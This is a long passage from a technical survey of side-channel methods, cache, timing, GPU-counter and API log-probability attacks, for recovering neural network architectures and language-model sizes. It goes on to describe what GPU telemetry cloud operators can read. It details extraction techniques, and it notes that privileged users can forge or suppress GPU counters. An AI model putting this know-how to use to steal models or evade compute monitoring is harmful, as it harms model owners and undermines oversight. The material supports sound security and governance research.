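Successive multiplications must have compatible dimensions, which provides information that the cache alone doesn't. If one layer has 64 filters and the next has K = 576, then 576 / 64 = 9, so the next layer's filters measure 3 × 3. If the quotient isn't the square of a whole number, the two layers can't be directly connected, and the network must have a branch or a shortcut there. An unusually long pause between two multiplications shows where a shortcut ends, because the program has to add two results there. The number of repeated multiplications of the same size indicates the batch size, because the software performs one multiplication per image in each convolutional layer.

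The same constraints help when a dimension is smaller than two blocks. No round then processes a full-sized block, so the spy can measure only a range. For one layer of ResNet-50, the true value of M was 784 and the measured range was 524 to 1,536. The spy had measured M as about 3,072 for the previous group of layers. Shrinking an image divides the number of positions by the square of a whole number, and only dividing by 4 gives a result in that range.

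Yan and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on a workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon processor. They also tested Intel's own library, MKL, whose code is secret. They found its block sizes by making a matrix gradually larger and noting when the number of rounds went up. The results are the number of architectures that still fit the measurements:

| Network | Possible architectures beforehand | Left with OpenBLAS | Left with MKL |
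|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | More than 4 × 10³⁵ | 16 | 64 |
| ResNet-50 | More than 5.8 × 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 6,144 |

MKL leaves more candidates because it handles small matrices differently.

The first column depends heavily on how one counts layers. In the preprint, a convolutional layer has 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 possible filter sizes, or 352 combinations, and VGG-16 has 13 such layers. The version that Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) published two years later gives only 5.4 × 10¹² for VGG-16, or 352⁵, apparently counting one layer for each of the network's five blocks, within which the layers repeat. Both versions leave 16 candidates, which is the more useful figure because an attacker could train and compare 16 networks, at hours or days each.

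The remaining uncertainty may matter even less to someone who only wants the parameter count. The spy can't tell whether a network shrinks its images with a pooling layer or by moving its filters in larger steps. Pooling layers have no parameters, so candidates that differ only in this way have the same parameter count.

The method needs no training runs on known networks and doesn't choose from a list of models, so it could in principle work on a customer's own design. But it relies on conventions that VGG and ResNet follow, such as square filters and filter counts in multiples of 64, to keep the number of candidates small. It also works only if the multiplications run on the CPU. A customer who rents GPUs normally runs them on the GPU, where a program watching the CPU's cache can't observe them.

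### Which library functions ran

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache*, avoided this limit with a spy program, DeepRecon, that also uses Flush+Reload but monitors TensorFlow functions that the CPU runs once for each layer. Convolution, pooling and other operations each have their own function. The CPU may call these functions even when a GPU does the arithmetic, so Hong and colleagues argue that the attack works whatever processor runs the model. They describe their test machine only by its CPU, an Intel Core i7 for laptops.

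The spy program recovers the number of layers of each type and their order, but not their dimensions, so a network twice as wide would look the same. On 13 image networks, the recovered counts were nearly correct. For a single forward pass, the paper's table gives 1.1 errors in 62 operations for VGG19 and 2.3 in 173 for ResNet50, while the text gives 2.6 and 3.1. The table compares the average of ten counts with the true count, so errors in opposite directions cancel out, which may explain its lower figures.

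Hong and colleagues then trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to identify the network from eight such counts. They used 50 observations of each network. The best tree identified all 13 networks correctly. Average accuracy across their tests was 90%, rising to 99% for identifying only the network's family, such as VGG or ResNet. They expect a classifier trained on one machine to work on another, since the number of layers doesn't depend on the hardware. This makes function calls easier to use than timing or cache misses, which an attacker has to measure again for each kind of processor.

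DeepRecon can also count the layers that the customer has frozen during fine-tuning, because TensorFlow calls a particular function for every layer whose weights it updates. This count would help interpret the job's memory use, which depends heavily on how many weights are frozen.

The 13 networks were all public designs. *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, a later paper involving some of the same researchers, applies Flush+Reload to unique architectures that companies have spent heavily to develop and then deployed in the cloud.

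### Total run time

The simplest signal is how long a model takes to answer. Layers run one after another, so a deeper network generally takes longer. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) assumed an attacker who can send inputs to a model and time the responses, without running anything on the same machine.

To turn a time into a depth, the attacker needs a processor of the same type. Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks of known depth on an Intel Xeon server processor and fitted several statistical models to the results. They then tested three networks for small images:

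| True depth | Parameters | Time | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers | 309,290 | 0.036 s | 8.8 |
| 11 layers | 595,242 | 0.107 s | 10.15 |
| 13 layers | 1,334,442 | 0.186 s | 12.8 |

All three estimates were rounded up, which makes them correct. Ordinary rounding would have turned 10.15 into 10 instead of the correct 11. Three networks are also a very small test. In the broader evaluation, the best model's mean squared error was 3.77, a typical error of about two layers.

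Run time depends on a network's width as well as its depth, so a single run time can't determine both. In the paper's measurements, a 16-layer network with 138.4 million parameters took 0.60 seconds, while a 19-layer one with 136.6 million took 0.55 seconds because its layers were different. Run time also depends on input size. AlexNet took 0.29 seconds on images of 28 × 28 pixels and 0.37 seconds on color images of 32 × 32.

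Duddu and colleagues measured processor time on the machine itself, averaged over 20 runs, with a clock that ignores other programs. A remote user's timings would also include network delays. They explain how one might subtract these delays but did not test the method.

They also used the estimated depth to build substitute networks. An automated search tried 50 architectures of that depth and kept the most accurate one. The substitutes came within five percentage points of the originals' accuracy, but their sizes were quite different. The smallest original had 309,290 parameters and its substitute had 535,114, while the largest had 1,334,442 and its substitute had 889,834. A substitute's size is therefore poor evidence of the target's size, even when the two are about equally accurate.

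### Small networks and favorable conditions

The experiments used various signals, but their targets and conditions were similar:

| Experiment | Neural networks | Processor | What the observer recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | One benchmark network with different input sizes | GeForce GTX 745 | Size of the input layer |
| Dutta and colleagues | One hidden layer with four widths | P100 | Differences between the widths |
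| Zhang and colleagues | Deep-learning programs among 18 applications | P100 and V100 | Name of the application |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 PyTorch models for photographs | Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs | Name of the model |
| Yan and colleagues | VGG-16 and ResNet-50 | Intel Xeon CPU | Most layer dimensions |
| Hong and colleagues | 13 image networks | Intel Core i7 CPU | Types, number and order of layers |
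| Duddu and colleagues | Three small image networks | Intel Xeon CPU | Depth |

Attackers recovered dimensions or layer counts only from image classifiers and small benchmarks running on a single processor. They also knew which software the target used. Attacks on CPU caches can't work without this knowledge, because the attacker has to know which code to watch. Most of the other methods need sample runs of known networks, usually on the same kind of hardware as the target's.

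An operator could meet some of these requirements more easily than a co-tenant could. It owns identical machines, can run as many test networks on them as it likes, and knows which other jobs share the hardware. But it may not know which library versions a customer has installed.

The noise tests suggest that results depend heavily on what else is running. Kim and colleagues' score fell from 94% to 50% when the number of other programs varied, even though they only had to pick the right model from a set of 20. Dutta and colleagues propose starting idle work on the GPU to keep other programs away, but they note that this is harder when the spy doesn't control the target.

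The newest experiments don't settle what one user could learn about another's model on the GPUs that now train and serve the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested three generations of NVIDIA chips, but not Hopper, which includes the H100. Zhang and colleagues tested the first two generations of NVLink and left the third to future work, along with NVSwitch, the device that connects the GPUs in newer servers. Both papers show that users sharing a GPU system can still recognize each other's programs, but neither recovers a neural network's dimensions.

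## Do these methods work on large language models?

Most of the experiments that recovered whole sequences of layers targeted image classifiers, whose architectures take many numbers to describe. In VGG-16, each of the 13 convolutional layers can have its own number of filters and its own filter size. Language models are much larger but have a simpler structure. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of the same shape, so an observer who works out the shape of one layer knows the shape of the other 31. Language models are difficult targets because the companies running them divide them among GPUs, process many users' requests together and often store the weights at low precision.

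### A short list of dimensions

The hidden dimension determines at least one side of nearly every large matrix in a transformer, and designers choose it from a short list of round numbers. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of 39 open language models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. These models have only ten different hidden dimensions, all multiples of 64, so rounding a rough estimate often gives the exact value.

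But the hidden dimension is a weak indicator of a model's size, because designers reuse the same values. Fourteen of the 39 models have a hidden dimension of 2,048, and they range from 1.24 billion to 30.5 billion parameters. An observer also needs the depth, the feed-forward width and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of experts.

Some newer models have more than one kind of layer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 combines ordinary attention layers with linear attention, for which computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than the square of its length. Some layers in OLMo 3, from the research institute AI2, relate each token only to nearby tokens. The repeating unit in such models is a group of layers, so an observer who measured only one layer would misjudge the rest.

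### One layer on eight GPUs

Tensor parallelism changes the shapes in a kernel trace, because each GPU multiplies by only part of each matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs, the usual way of splitting gives these shapes, where K is the length of each token's vector before the multiplication and N its length afterwards:

| Multiplication | Whole matrix (K × N) | Part on each GPU (K × N) |
|---|---|---|
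| Queries | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 512 |
| Keys | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,096 × 128 |
| Values | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,096 × 128 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 512 × 4,096 |
| Each feed-forward expansion | 4,096 × 14,336 | 4,096 × 1,792 |
| Feed-forward contraction | 14,336 × 4,096 | 1,792 × 4,096 |
| Final projection | 4,096 × 128,256 | 4,096 × 16,032 |

An observer who mistook the right-hand column for a complete model would count 27.3 million parameters per layer instead of 218.1 million, and about 1 billion in total instead of 8 billion.

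The shapes suggest that the matrices are incomplete. Llama's attention output matrix is normally square, but here N is eight times K. The feed-forward width is normally larger than the hidden dimension, but here it is 1,792, less than half of 4,096. The trace also contains two communication steps per layer, one after the attention output and one after the contraction, because each GPU has only a partial sum at those points and the GPUs have to add them together.

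Once the observer knows that the model is split into eight parts, they can multiply one GPU's values by eight to get the feed-forward width and the number of attention heads. This also works for the eight key-value heads, because each GPU holds one. It would fail for the key-value heads on 16 GPUs, because the software would have to copy each head to two GPUs and the observer would count 16 heads instead of eight.

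Durations are harder to scale up than shapes. An H100 has 132 computing units. If each handles one 128 × 128 tile at a time, the full feed-forward expansion for 2,048 tokens takes 14 rounds, and an eighth of it takes 2. The smaller multiplication takes about a seventh of the time, rather than an eighth, because some units are idle in its last round.

Pipeline parallelism creates a different problem because each GPU's trace lacks whole layers. In the arrangement Meta used for most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, an observer would need 16 traces, one from each stage, to count all 126 layers. An operator could collect them all because it can see which of its machines a customer has rented, but someone who shares only one machine with the customer can't collect traces from the others.

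### Changing batches, experts and low precision

Training usually repeats the same batch size and text length for long periods, so one iteration looks much like the next. Online services are less regular. *StriaTrace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts training, which aims for throughput, with online inference, which has to meet strict targets for each response. A serving engine can't hold back a request until it has a full batch, so most engines use continuous batching, where new requests join and finished ones leave between forward passes.

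The number of tokens in a pass, M, then changes constantly. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B is generating text for 16 users, so M = 16, and a new prompt of 1,024 tokens joins, so M = 1,040. The number of operations in one feed-forward expansion rises from 1.9 billion to 122 billion. The duration rises about sixfold, from 35 to 204 microseconds, if the H100 reads memory at full speed in the smaller pass and performs 600 trillion operations per second in the larger one. EZClone's classifier relied on durations, so it would have to work despite variation this large.

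The same variation helps an observer who can see matrix shapes, because a few passes are enough to distinguish M from the dimensions of the weights.

Mixture-of-experts layers affect the operation count more than the shapes. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a model Ellis and colleagues list, has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.4 billion for each token. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token. An observer who counted the operations for one token and assumed an ordinary transformer would underestimate the model's size by a factor of about nine.

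The shapes contain the missing information:

- An expert has three matrices of 2,048 × 768, or 4.7 million parameters.
- The small multiplication that chooses among the experts has 128 outputs.
- The experts in 48 layers therefore have 48 × 128 × 4.7 million = 29.0 billion parameters, nearly the whole model.

This calculation needs a trace that separates the kernels well. Software often computes all of a layer's experts in one grouped kernel, whose work depends on how many tokens each expert receives. If the customer has divided the experts among GPUs, a trace from one GPU contains only some of the experts.

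Low precision mainly affects how many bytes the weights take. The combined query, key and value matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has 25.2 million weights, which take 50.3 MB at 16 bits and 12.6 MB at 4 bits. An observer who saw 12.6 MB and assumed 16 bits would infer that the matrix was a quarter of its true size. The multiplication takes the same number of operations either way, so a profiler that counts both bytes and operations can reveal the mistake.

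### Checking a claimed size with Wave

Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, apply this kind of arithmetic to language models to check a claim about a model's size without looking at the weights. A provider could save money by running a smaller model than it promised, and a user who sees only the answers might not notice.

The paper's code, sept-usc's *Wave*, collects data with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA profiler that reads hardware counters for individual kernels. The code records counters related to the number of operations in each matrix multiplication, and the bytes the GPU loads for the queries, keys and values. An introductory experiment on a GeForce RTX 5080 varies the hidden dimension and depth of a Llama model and plots how the operation counts change.

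The main lower-bound test has the model generate two tokens and uses only the pass that produces the second. In that pass, M is the batch size, and prompt length has almost no effect on the matrix multiplications.

The principle can be worked out for Llama 3.1 8B with a batch of four texts and 16-bit weights. An ideal profiler would report 201.3 million operations and about 50.3 MB loaded for the combined query, key and value multiplication:

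- Number of weights = 50.3 million bytes / 2 = 25.2 million
- Batch size = 201.3 million operations / (2 × 25.2 million) = 4

The weights also constrain the hidden dimension h. If the keys and values are each a quarter as wide as the queries, the matrix has 1.5h² weights, so h is 4,096. If they are equally wide, it has 3h² weights and h is about 2,896. If they are an eighth as wide, h is about 4,487. Only 4,096 is a multiple of 64, so it is by far the most likely. Measurements from the other matrices constrain the feed-forward width, and the number of repetitions gives the depth.

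Real counters are less exact, so a check has to allow some tolerance, and several sets of dimensions may fit within it.

Wave doesn't have to choose one of them. It searches for a set of dimensions that fits the measurements but violates the claim. If it finds none, the claim stands. sept-usc tests this with claims at 0.75 and 1.25 times the true size, which for Llama 3.1 8B would be 6.0 and 10.0 billion parameters:

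| Claim for an 8.0-billion-parameter model | True? | Correct result | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6.0 billion | Yes | No solution | False positive |
| At least 10.0 billion | No | Solution found | False negative |
| At most 6.0 billion | No | Solution found | False negative |
| At most 10.0 billion | Yes | No solution | False positive |

A method that passed all four tests would have estimated the model's size to within about 25%. That would be enough to tell an 8-billion-parameter model from one with 3 billion, but not necessarily from one with 7 billion.

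The lower-bound tests cover several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on a GeForce RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100. The upper-bound data come from layers with a hidden dimension of 1,024 and a feed-forward width of 4,096, much smaller than those of Llama 3.1 8B, run with a batch size of 4. The documentation defines the errors but doesn't list error rates, so readers can't tell from it how reliable the check is.

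It also gives no figure for the slowdown, although the code measures it both with a single timing counter and with all the counters that Wave uses. Using the full set is probably slow. *XSP* (2019), a study of profiling for machine learning, explains that a GPU has few hardware counters, so a profiler that needs many measurements has to run each kernel several times. In one of its examples, recording each layer added 157 milliseconds to a prediction, and recording individual kernels as well brought the total to 490.3 milliseconds.

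Wave suits occasional inspection better than continuous monitoring, because someone has to attach a profiler to the job, and users would notice if a busy service ran every kernel several times.

### Estimating size from response times

Ellis and colleagues propose NightVision, a method that needs no access to the GPU. It uses only the model's API, through which programs send text to the model and receive answers. They assume that the API returns the log-probability of each token the model picks, which measures how likely that token was under the model. The observer also times each response.

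#### The hidden dimension

The method starts with the final projection, which turns a vector whose length is the hidden dimension into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores from many prompts form a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table has 128,256 columns, but each row is computed from a vector of only 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 rows can be independent and any others are combinations of those. Counting the independent rows gives the hidden dimension.

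Carlini and colleagues had already used this fact in 2024, with an API option that let them raise or lower the score of a chosen token. Major providers have since removed or restricted that option. Without it, an observer learns a token's log-probability only when the model outputs that token.

Ellis and colleagues get around this by sending each prompt up to a million times. They use 20,000 prompts of five unusual characters each, such as mixtures of Braille and emoji, for which the model has no obvious continuation. They keep only the tokens that appear for all the prompts they retain. Rounding errors make every row slightly independent of the others, so a program has to look for the point where real structure ends and noise begins.

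Across 32 models, the average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For Llama 3.1 8B, the program placed the hidden dimension between 1,655 and 3,077, well below the true 4,096, even after a million runs of each prompt. Ellis and colleagues think the table was still too small to show all the independent rows.

#### Depth and parameter count

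To estimate depth, they send long prompts, ask for a single token and measure how long it takes to arrive. With long enough prompts, the attention calculation takes up most of the time, and its cost grows with the square of the prompt length:

response time ≈ β × layers × hidden dimension × (prompt length)² + α

The constants β and α come from running models of known dimensions and timing them. Both constants depend on the GPU, the software, the numerical precision and how the model is divided among GPUs.

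The formula contains only the product of depth and hidden dimension, so timing alone can't separate the two. For Llama 3.1 8B the product is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. Models with the same proportions and vocabulary could have the same product but very different sizes:

| Layers | Hidden dimension | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 4.0 billion |
| 32 | 4,096 | 8.0 billion |
| 16 | 8,192 | 16.1 billion |

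NightVision needs the hidden dimension first because an observer who estimated it at half its true value would get twice the true depth and about half the true parameter count.

The results depend on which hidden dimension goes into the formula:

| Estimate | Models | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and parameter count, with an accurate hidden dimension | At least 3 billion parameters | About 53% |
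| Depth, with the estimated hidden dimension | 4 to 30 billion parameters | About 25% |
| Parameter count, with the estimated hidden dimension | 4 to 30 billion parameters | About 65% |

Oddly, the depth estimate is more accurate with the less accurate estimate of the hidden dimension. The rows may cover different sets of models, so we can't conclude that the less accurate input caused the improvement.

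An error of 53% would put Llama 3.1 8B at 3.8 or 12.3 billion parameters. The estimates were much more accurate for some models, such as Qwen2.5 7B, where the errors were about 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count. For models below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%, because attention didn't dominate the response time. Errors were also large for IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, because it accepts only 4,096 tokens. By Ellis and colleagues' formula, attention doesn't start to dominate in Llama 3.1 8B until about 16,000 tokens.

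More measurements barely reduced the error, because relatively few requests were enough to determine how response time grew with prompt length. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from the formula. Ellis and colleagues found, for example, that Qwen 3.5 models need a different β from the other models, because only some of their layers use ordinary attention. An observer who didn't know the model family would use the wrong β.

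Estimating the parameter count requires further assumptions about proportions, such as the ratio of feed-forward width to hidden dimension. The program looks these up for models it knows and otherwise uses Llama's values. An observer of a secret model would have only these defaults, so the errors may be larger than those published. The defaults fail badly for mixture-of-experts models. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, they give 3.2 billion parameters instead of 30.5 billion, even with the correct depth and hidden dimension, because the formula has no term for the number of experts.

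#### Cost and access

The timing step takes about 10 million tokens, while finding the hidden dimension typically takes 400 billion. That is 12 to 190 times as many as the earlier method with the extra API option. Someone who already knew the hidden dimension, for instance from a kernel trace, could do only the timing step.

The timing conditions were favorable because each model had a GPU to itself and handled one request at a time, whereas a request to a public service may share a forward pass with other users' texts. Ellis and colleagues showed that the constants can be transferred between an A100 and an H200 with an average error of about 50%, but they had to time several models on both. If a provider divided a model among eight GPUs and an observer used constants from one GPU, the observer would greatly underestimate the model's depth because the responses would be faster.

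### The scale of the tests

Researchers have fairly often recovered the hidden dimension of language models, and have estimated depth and parameter count within a wide margin. Wave's counters can put bounds on a model's size, and a full kernel trace should in principle give all the dimensions. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in that field, concludes that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters.

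The largest models in the NightVision tests have about 30 billion parameters, and each ran on a single H100. The RTX 5080 in the Wave tests has 16 GB of memory, enough for at most 8 billion 16-bit parameters. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider the opposite of sharding, where one GPU is split between the target and the observer. The observer reads power and temperature from its own slice with nvidia-smi, without administrator rights. Any model that fits in such a slice is small by current standards.

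None of these experiments recovers the architecture of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B while it runs across many GPUs. That model has 13 times as many parameters as the largest NightVision model, and its 16-bit weights don't fit on a server with eight H100s. The arithmetic for split matrices suggests that recovery is possible with traces from every pipeline stage, but an experiment would also have to deal with incomplete traces, grouped experts and constantly changing batches.

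Collecting records from that many processors is feasible. *LatencyPrism* (2026) describes a monitoring system that ran for over six months on a cluster of thousands of AI processors, without restarts or changes to the customers' code. When a production language model's responses slow down, the system traces the model in detail to find the cause. The paper does not test how accurately those traces identify a model's dimensions.

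## Which of these measurements does a cloud operator have?

Tracing thousands of processors in detail, as LatencyPrism did, requires access to the software running on them. A cloud operator controls that software when customers upload models to its serving platform, but customers who rent a whole server control everything from the operating system up.

Most readings come from the GPU's driver, the software through which an operating system uses the GPU. Whoever administers the driver decides who can read what. The operator can also get readings from the server's management controller, which doesn't need the driver.

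### NVML and DCGM

NVIDIA has two standard monitoring interfaces. NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, comes with the driver, and nvidia-smi gets its figures from it. DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, is a separate program for monitoring many machines, and it adds readings from hardware counters. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists hundreds of DCGM readings, most of which concern temperatures, errors and the state of the hardware. The ones below depend on what the customer is running:

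| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Memory used | Megabytes of GPU memory in use |
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which at least one kernel was running |
| Memory utilization | Share of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory |
| Power | Watts |
| Energy | Total since the driver last loaded, in thousandths of a joule |
| SM activity | Share of time the computing units had work, averaged over all units |
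| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix multiplication circuits were active |
| DRAM activity | Share of clock cycles with traffic to or from GPU memory |
| NVLink and PCIe traffic | Bytes per second to other GPUs and over the bus to the CPU |

Memory used and memory utilization are easy to confuse. A serving engine that has reserved 72 GB of an 80 GB GPU and is waiting for requests uses 90% of the GPU's memory, but the GPU's memory utilization is close to zero.

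These readings are slow compared with the work they measure. NVML calculates utilization over a period of one-sixth of a second to one second, depending on the product, according to NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*. DCGM collects the metrics in the last four rows of the table once a second by default and at most ten times a second, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*. Operators may choose to sample less often.

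Llama 3.1 8B can complete a forward pass in about 4.5 milliseconds when generating text on an H100. At that speed, a one-second reading would average over more than 200 passes, and a reading at DCGM's fastest setting would average over about 20. NVIDIA describes the counter readings as "interval averages, not a kernel trace" and advises developers to use a profiler to find out which kernel caused a value.

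Requesting many counters makes the readings less precise, because a GPU can read only certain counters together. On a T4, DCGM can read SM activity and tensor activity at the same time, but on a V100 it has to alternate between them and estimate each from samples. If the operator requests readings too often while DCGM is alternating, it returns zeros.

Most of the readings describe a whole GPU, which is enough when one customer has the GPU to itself. On a shared GPU, the operator needs separate figures for each process (running program). The driver can list how much memory each process holds, but utilization per process is not accurate, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*. DCGM can also read the driver's accounting records for individual processes if its background service runs with administrator rights or someone has already switched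 accounting on.

The division between the two interfaces has become less clear. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) compares nvidia-smi, which is easy to use but gives limited data, with DCGM, which gives more and better data but requires extra software. GPM, a newer part of NVML, gives the better data without the extra software. It works on Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and on later ones.

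### What "GPU utilization" measures

GPU utilization is probably the best known and most misleading of these readings. It measures how much of the time the GPU was running any work, but not how much of the chip was in use. The spy program in Kim and colleagues' experiments ran an empty loop on a single GPU thread. Alone on an H100, that loop would show 100% utilization while occupying one of 132 computing units and multiplying no matrices.

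SM activity does reflect how much of the chip has work. In NVIDIA's example, a kernel with a fifth as many blocks as the GPU has computing units gives an SM activity of 20% if it runs for the whole interval. But a kernel that fills every unit for a fifth of the interval also gives 20%, and a unit counts as active even when it is only waiting for data.

Tensor activity is closer to a measure of useful arithmetic, because language models do most of their calculations in the matrix multiplication circuits. But it can be higher than the share of peak speed a program achieves. In NVIDIA's demonstration, DCGM shows tensor activity of about 93% while a test program keeps an A100 busy with matrix multiplications. The program achieves about 253 trillion operations per second, or 81% of the A100's rated maximum of 312 trillion.

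A language model can keep GPU utilization high while using little of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. When Llama 3.1 8B generates text for 16 users on an H100, each pass takes about 240 billion operations and at least 4.5 milliseconds. That is at most 54 trillion operations per second, about 5% of the H100's rated maximum at 16 bits. GPU utilization could still be near 100%, because some kernel is nearly always running.

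### Who may read performance counters

Ordinary users could once read an NVIDIA GPU's performance counters, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues used them to spy on a neighboring program. NVIDIA responded to their first paper, *Rendered Insecure*, with a security notice in November 2018. Since early 2019, its drivers (from version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows) have let administrators reserve the counters for themselves. NVIDIA tells users who get a permission error to run their tool as an administrator or have an administrator give other users access.

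On Linux, access requires full administrator rights or one of two narrower permissions. Driver version R610 introduced finer control, with three separate rights that an administrator can grant to a user or group:

- profiling one's own programs
- profiling the whole GPU
- collecting hardware traces of the whole GPU

These rights apply to every GPU on the machine, but they don't let users profile a GPU they couldn't already use.

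The restriction protects one user of a machine from another. It doesn't necessarily favor the cloud operator, because the administrator is whoever runs the operating system that contains the driver, which can be the customer. According to *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a support article from the GPU rental company Crusoe, an ordinary user's profiler on an H100 fails with the permission error, but a customer with administrator rights can check and change the driver's setting. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of control when they installed an older driver in their own virtual machine to read the NVLink counters.

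A customer running a container, which is a packaged program that uses the host machine's operating system, doesn't control the driver. NVIDIA says that someone has to allow access to the counters on the host machine or start the container with extra rights. If the operator administers the machine, it can read the counters and block the customer from reading them.

Reading counters with DCGM also conflicts with using NVIDIA's developer profilers, because both need the same hardware. If the operator is collecting tensor activity, a customer who starts a profiler on the same machine may get an error. Someone then has to pause DCGM, which leaves gaps in the operator's record for every GPU that this copy of DCGM monitors. A customer who is allowed to profile could therefore find out indirectly that someone is collecting counter data.

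### Readings from the management controller

A data center server contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own processor and network connection. Operators use it to restart servers and watch for overheating, and it works even when the server's operating system is not running. It communicates with the GPUs directly, so it can take readings regardless of what software the customer has installed. Operators usually query it through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers.

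All the documented controllers report power. NVIDIA's Mission Control manual for the DGX GB200, a recent server, lists power, energy, voltage and temperature for each GPU, and power and temperature for its memory. It warns that the available readings can change with the firmware. *GET*, a page in Lenovo's server documentation, describes a request that returns a single GPU's power in watts. NVIDIA also sells power management software that, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, uses the controller to set power limits and to collect power readings and "performance telemetry" from servers with GPUs from the H100 to the GB300.

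Evidence on memory use comes from a configuration file that Google publishes for management controllers in servers with GB200 GPUs. Besides power, energy and temperature, the file requests three kinds of reading that relate to the customer's work:

- how much of the GPU's memory capacity is in use
- memory bandwidth
- traffic on each of the GPU's 18 NVLink connections

On this hardware, an operator can apparently see how much memory a job uses without running any software in the customer's system. The file gives priority to power, energy and temperature but not to memory capacity, so the controller may update the memory reading less often.

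Tensor activity is less certain. The same file requests 21 further GPM readings but identifies them only by bit position. Tensor activity is one of the standard GPM readings available through the driver, so it is probably among the 21.

The file shows what a controller can request, but it isn't evidence that Google stores the responses. NVIDIA's catalog would show which readings each product supports, but NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists the catalog only by its number in NVOnline, a document service for business partners. The specification for managing eight-GPU Hopper boards through the controller is listed the same way, so a customer who rents H100s can't easily look up what the controller reports about them.

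### Renting a whole GPU or server

Many cloud customers rent a virtual machine with one or more whole GPUs. The operator's hypervisor passes each GPU through to the virtual machine, whose operating system loads its own NVIDIA driver. While the virtual machine is running, the operator's side has no driver for that GPU, so an operator who ran nvidia-smi or DCGM on the host would not see it.

The operator can still get driver readings if the customer installs an agent, a small program that sends data out of the virtual machine. Amazon's CloudWatch agent and Google Cloud's Ops Agent can collect GPU readings. Customers install them to see their own machines on the provider's dashboards, but the data pass through the provider's systems. NVIDIA has a similar service for whole fleets. Its *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent that collects DCGM readings continuously and a description of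 each enrolled machine once, or when it changes.

A customer who administers the GPU driver could falsify the readings an agent sends to the operator. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that a privileged user can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its use. They propose instead sending the GPU timed puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, and inferring from delays whether it is busy with something else. This also requires running a program on the GPU, so an operator couldn't do it on a passed-through GPU without the customer's cooperation.

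On a bare-metal server, the customer gets the whole machine without a hypervisor, so the operator cannot inspect ordinary memory from outside the operating system, as it can with a virtual machine. This makes little difference to GPU readings, because in both cases the customer administers the driver, and the operator has the management controller, its own power meters and whatever an agent sends.

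### Virtual and partitioned GPUs

When several virtual machines share a GPU, the operator has to run NVIDIA's software on the host (the machine underneath the virtual machines) to divide the GPU among them. It therefore gets driver readings that it would lack if the customer had rented the whole GPU. For each virtual GPU, NVIDIA lists:

- the name of the virtual machine
- the version of the driver inside it
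- the memory it uses
- its utilization
- the utilization of each process inside it

The operator can see from the last item how many programs the customer is running on the GPU and how the work is divided among them. None of the virtual GPU fields covers tensor activity. A host administrator might be able to read the tensor activity counter for the whole GPU, but the figure would combine the work of all the customers sharing it.

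Multi-Instance GPU, which can split a GPU into up to seven partitions, avoids this mixing. DCGM can report readings for the whole GPU or for each partition. In NVIDIA's example, an administrator splits one GPU into two partitions with about 20 GB each and monitors them separately. An operator whose own driver manages the partitions can therefore measure each customer's tensor activity separately.

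On AMD's MI300-series GPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's, the operator can read the power of the whole chip through the hypervisor, according to the company's *List of Available Metrics*. A virtual machine can't get this reading, which the observer in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiment used on an NVIDIA GPU. If the operator splits the GPU into partitions, the first one shows the chip's power and the others show zero, because they have no power sensors of their own.

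### Managed Kubernetes

Kubernetes is software that distributes containers over a group of machines. In a managed service, the operator runs Kubernetes and often administers the machines too. Because containers use the machine's driver, an operator that administers the machines can run NVML and DCGM alongside the customer's program. The customer doesn't have to install anything and may not be able to see the monitoring program.

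Basic readings such as memory used, utilization and power need no special preparation, but counter readings usually require setup. In NVIDIA Run:ai, a platform that schedules GPU jobs on Kubernetes, an administrator has to enable advanced metrics such as SM activity, tensor activity and memory bandwidth (*GPU Profiling Metrics*). This requires a change of settings, but not new hardware or access to the customer's program.

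Managed Kubernetes services differ in who administers the machines. Some run them as ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account, and the customer can log in as an administrator. The operator then has much the same access as with any passed-through GPU, except that it may supply the operating system image and the monitoring programs included in it. The customer can check which of these programs are running and may be able to remove them.

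### Managed training and serving platforms

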